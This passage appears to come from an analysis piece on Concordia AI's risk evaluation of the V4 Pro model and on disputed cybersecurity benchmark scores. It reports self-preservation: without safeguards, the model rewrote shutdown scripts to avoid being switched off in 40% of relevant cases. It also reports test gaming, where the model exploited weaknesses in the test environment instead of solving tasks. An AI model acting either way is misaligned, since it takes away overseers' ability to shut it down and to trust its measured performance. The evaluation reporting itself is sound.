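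Concordia AI evaluated the official version of V4 Pro for risks rather than general ability, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It compared the model with the April preview, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It also found that the model's safety had improved substantially since April, but that without added safeguards the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases.

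The cybersecurity finding is the most relevant to the earlier dispute. DeepSeek reported a higher Cybergym score for the official version than for any of the other models on its card, including Kimi K3, which scored 80.0. Concordia AI, using its own selection of tests, rated it below the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. DeepSeek had chosen and paid Concordia AI, so a US government interest can't be the only reason evaluators rated the model lower than DeepSeek's own scores suggested.

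The two results aren't directly comparable, because Concordia AI tested more than the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it gave no lag in months. It also saw some tendency for the model to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which is another reason for caution with benchmark scores. It found few cases where such a shortcut was available, so this probably had little effect on its own results.
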